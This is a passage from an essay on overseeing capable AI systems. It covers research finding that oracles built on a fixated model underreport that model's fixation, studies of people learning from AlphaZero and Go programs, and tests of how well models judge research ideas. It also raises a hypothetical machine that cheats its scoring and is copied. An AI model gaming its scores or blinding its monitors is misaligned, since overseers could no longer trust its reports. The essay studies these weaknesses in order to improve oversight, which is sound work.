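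Each oracle consistently underreported the fixation of the model it was built on. An oracle built on a food-fixated model could still detect an interest in submarines, and one built on a submarine-fixated model could still detect an interest in food, so the oracles hadn't lost the general ability to detect fixations. The researchers tested seven versions of the model for each fixation. They took the internal activity from two layers and gave the oracles either that activity or the difference between two models' activity.

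One possible explanation is that an oracle treats constant references to pasta as normal because its weights favour them. If so, a supervising head could share the planning head's bad habits along with its knowledge. A developer could avoid this by building the overseer from a copy of the model saved before the habit appeared, but that copy would lack any techniques the model had learned since.

This tests Christiano's design only indirectly, because the researchers trained each oracle after its model already had the fixation, which is close to the arrangement Christiano rejected. A supervising head trained alongside the planning head, and penalized for wrong answers throughout, might do better. The fixations were also artificial, and the models were tiny by current standards. But the result counts against assuming that an overseer will understand a model because it has the same weights.

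### Learning from game-playing machines

People can't acquire a model's techniques by copying its weights, so they need some kind of teaching. The best evidence that they can learn what a machine discovered by trial and error comes from games.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts AlphaZero had learned that people didn't know. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and rejected alternatives. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity *z* at each step of these lines, then looked for a list of numbers *v*, most of them zero, for which the product *v* · *z* was higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. Each such list represented a concept that might explain AlphaZero's preference. For some concepts they reversed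 the comparison, because a plan can also succeed by avoiding something.

The search for *v* required no human labels, so it could find concepts that have no name. The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system that lacked the concept to play better in positions where the concept applied. The concept also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in games between people.

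Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts. In one position, most players would use a rook to press the attack on Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

After seeing AlphaZero's moves in such positions, the grandmasters picked its moves more often in new positions, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves. They learned largely from examples, because Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them. An overseer may therefore be able to learn a technique that no person or machine can explain well.

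The result shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered, but not how much. It comes from a before-and-after comparison of four exceptional players and covers only concepts that had already proved teachable to a machine.

The evidence from Go covers many more people. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions had been fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. The gain in quality exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, didn't improve significantly, so the program was probably responsible.

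Some of this was copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that compared each move in 300 years of human games with the choice of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Players' agreement with the program had long been rising, but it rose steeply from 2017. Players also experimented much more with their openings between 2018 and 2021, while the quality of their moves improved, according to a finding cited in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*.

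They remain far behind the machines. The same paper gives AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, as 5,185, and says no human player has passed 3,900. By the standard formula, the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(1,285/400)) ≈ 0.0006

That is about one win in 1,600 games. People who study with a superhuman teacher for two years can get better and still be unable to judge some of its moves.

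### What makes a discovery easy to pass on

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,155 people to test how a machine's discovery spreads (*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, 2026). Each player made ten moves through a network in which every link carried a reward between −50 and +400. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the links worth 400.

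People tend to avoid immediate losses, so they rarely found this strategy by themselves. Of 600 people in groups without machines, only one discovered it. A simple reinforcement learning program found it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks, whereas a person could practise on six in about the same time.

The researchers divided the players into 30 groups, each with five generations of eight. Each generation after the first could watch players from the one before. In 15 of the groups, three of the first generation's players were machines. All 15 picked up the machines' strategy, and nine kept it in every later generation, while the other six eventually lost it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the people in these mixed groups described the strategy in writing, so many of them had understood it and weren't just copying moves.

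Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that people permanently adopt a machine's discovery if it is hard for them to find, easy to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, doesn't yet meet the second condition. Its predictions are extremely useful, but they haven't given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

Paper folding would probably meet all three conditions. A method that depends on tiny changes in a child's voice might fail the second, and one whose benefits appear years later would fail the third.

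The third condition is also a weakness if the learners are supposed to be overseers. In the experiment, 86.7 per cent of people chose to learn from the highest-scoring player available, which was sensible because the score measured exactly what they wanted. If a machine had found a way to cheat the scoring, the same habit would have led people to copy the cheat. An overseer therefore needs to know why a technique scores well in order to judge it.

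### Repeating the trials

An overseer that doubts a model's report can repeat the trial. This usually takes less work than making the discovery, because the overseer can skip most of the techniques that failed. In the earlier example, a developer needed about 50 children per method to detect a moderate difference between two ways of teaching fractions. Testing ten techniques would take 500 children, but comparing the technique the model reported as best with the usual method would take only 100.

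The best current models are good at learning from a series of experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant designed an experiment, had a separate coding agent run it, and used the result to design the next one. The score depended on how much compute a participant's experiments needed to match the best expert's result.

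Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the efficiency of the expert baseline (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37) and about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months. When Sherburn measured only the quality of the final result, the doubling time was 14.6 months.

An overseer can easily repeat trials on these problems, because each experiment needs only computing time. Repeating trials is far less useful if each one takes years, and a dangerous trial could cause the harm that oversight is meant to prevent. As Christiano told Alfour, no AI system, aligned or not, will have practical experience with plans that would destroy the world. Overseers have to judge such plans in advance, and models are much worse at that than at learning by trial and error.

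In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A language model wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. On the final test of 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher.

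A score of 60 per cent means about 55 pairs right, while guessing would get 46 right on average. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5's lead over guessing is only just larger than chance could explain. Almost all the other models scored too close to 50 per cent to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 did better, scoring 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

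The human figure also needs careful interpretation. Researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion, counting only judgements they felt strongly about, and to 77 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Some disagreements had simple causes, such as one person misreading a proposal. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had written little reasoning and had no web search. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time and help.

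Nobody carried out the proposed research, so TASTE measures agreement with experts and can't show who was right. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a test that depends less on opinions. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches and on how likely their ideas were to succeed.

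The contrast with TasteVal suggests that current models are better at learning from results than at judging ideas before they are tested, but this is tentative because the tests used different tasks and measures of success. If it holds, an overseer that sees the results of a model's trials has a much easier job than one that must approve each trial beforehand.

Training on past results may narrow the gap. In eight social sciences, researchers trained language models on records of which studies had appeared in which tier of journal, then asked them to place new research pitches in one of four tiers. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The best models' accuracy ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology, far above that of leading general-purpose models. But a journal's tier reflects what editors and reviewers thought of a study. A model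 trained this way may have learned to predict their verdicts without learning which findings are true, the same flaw that makes a human simulator a poor overseer.
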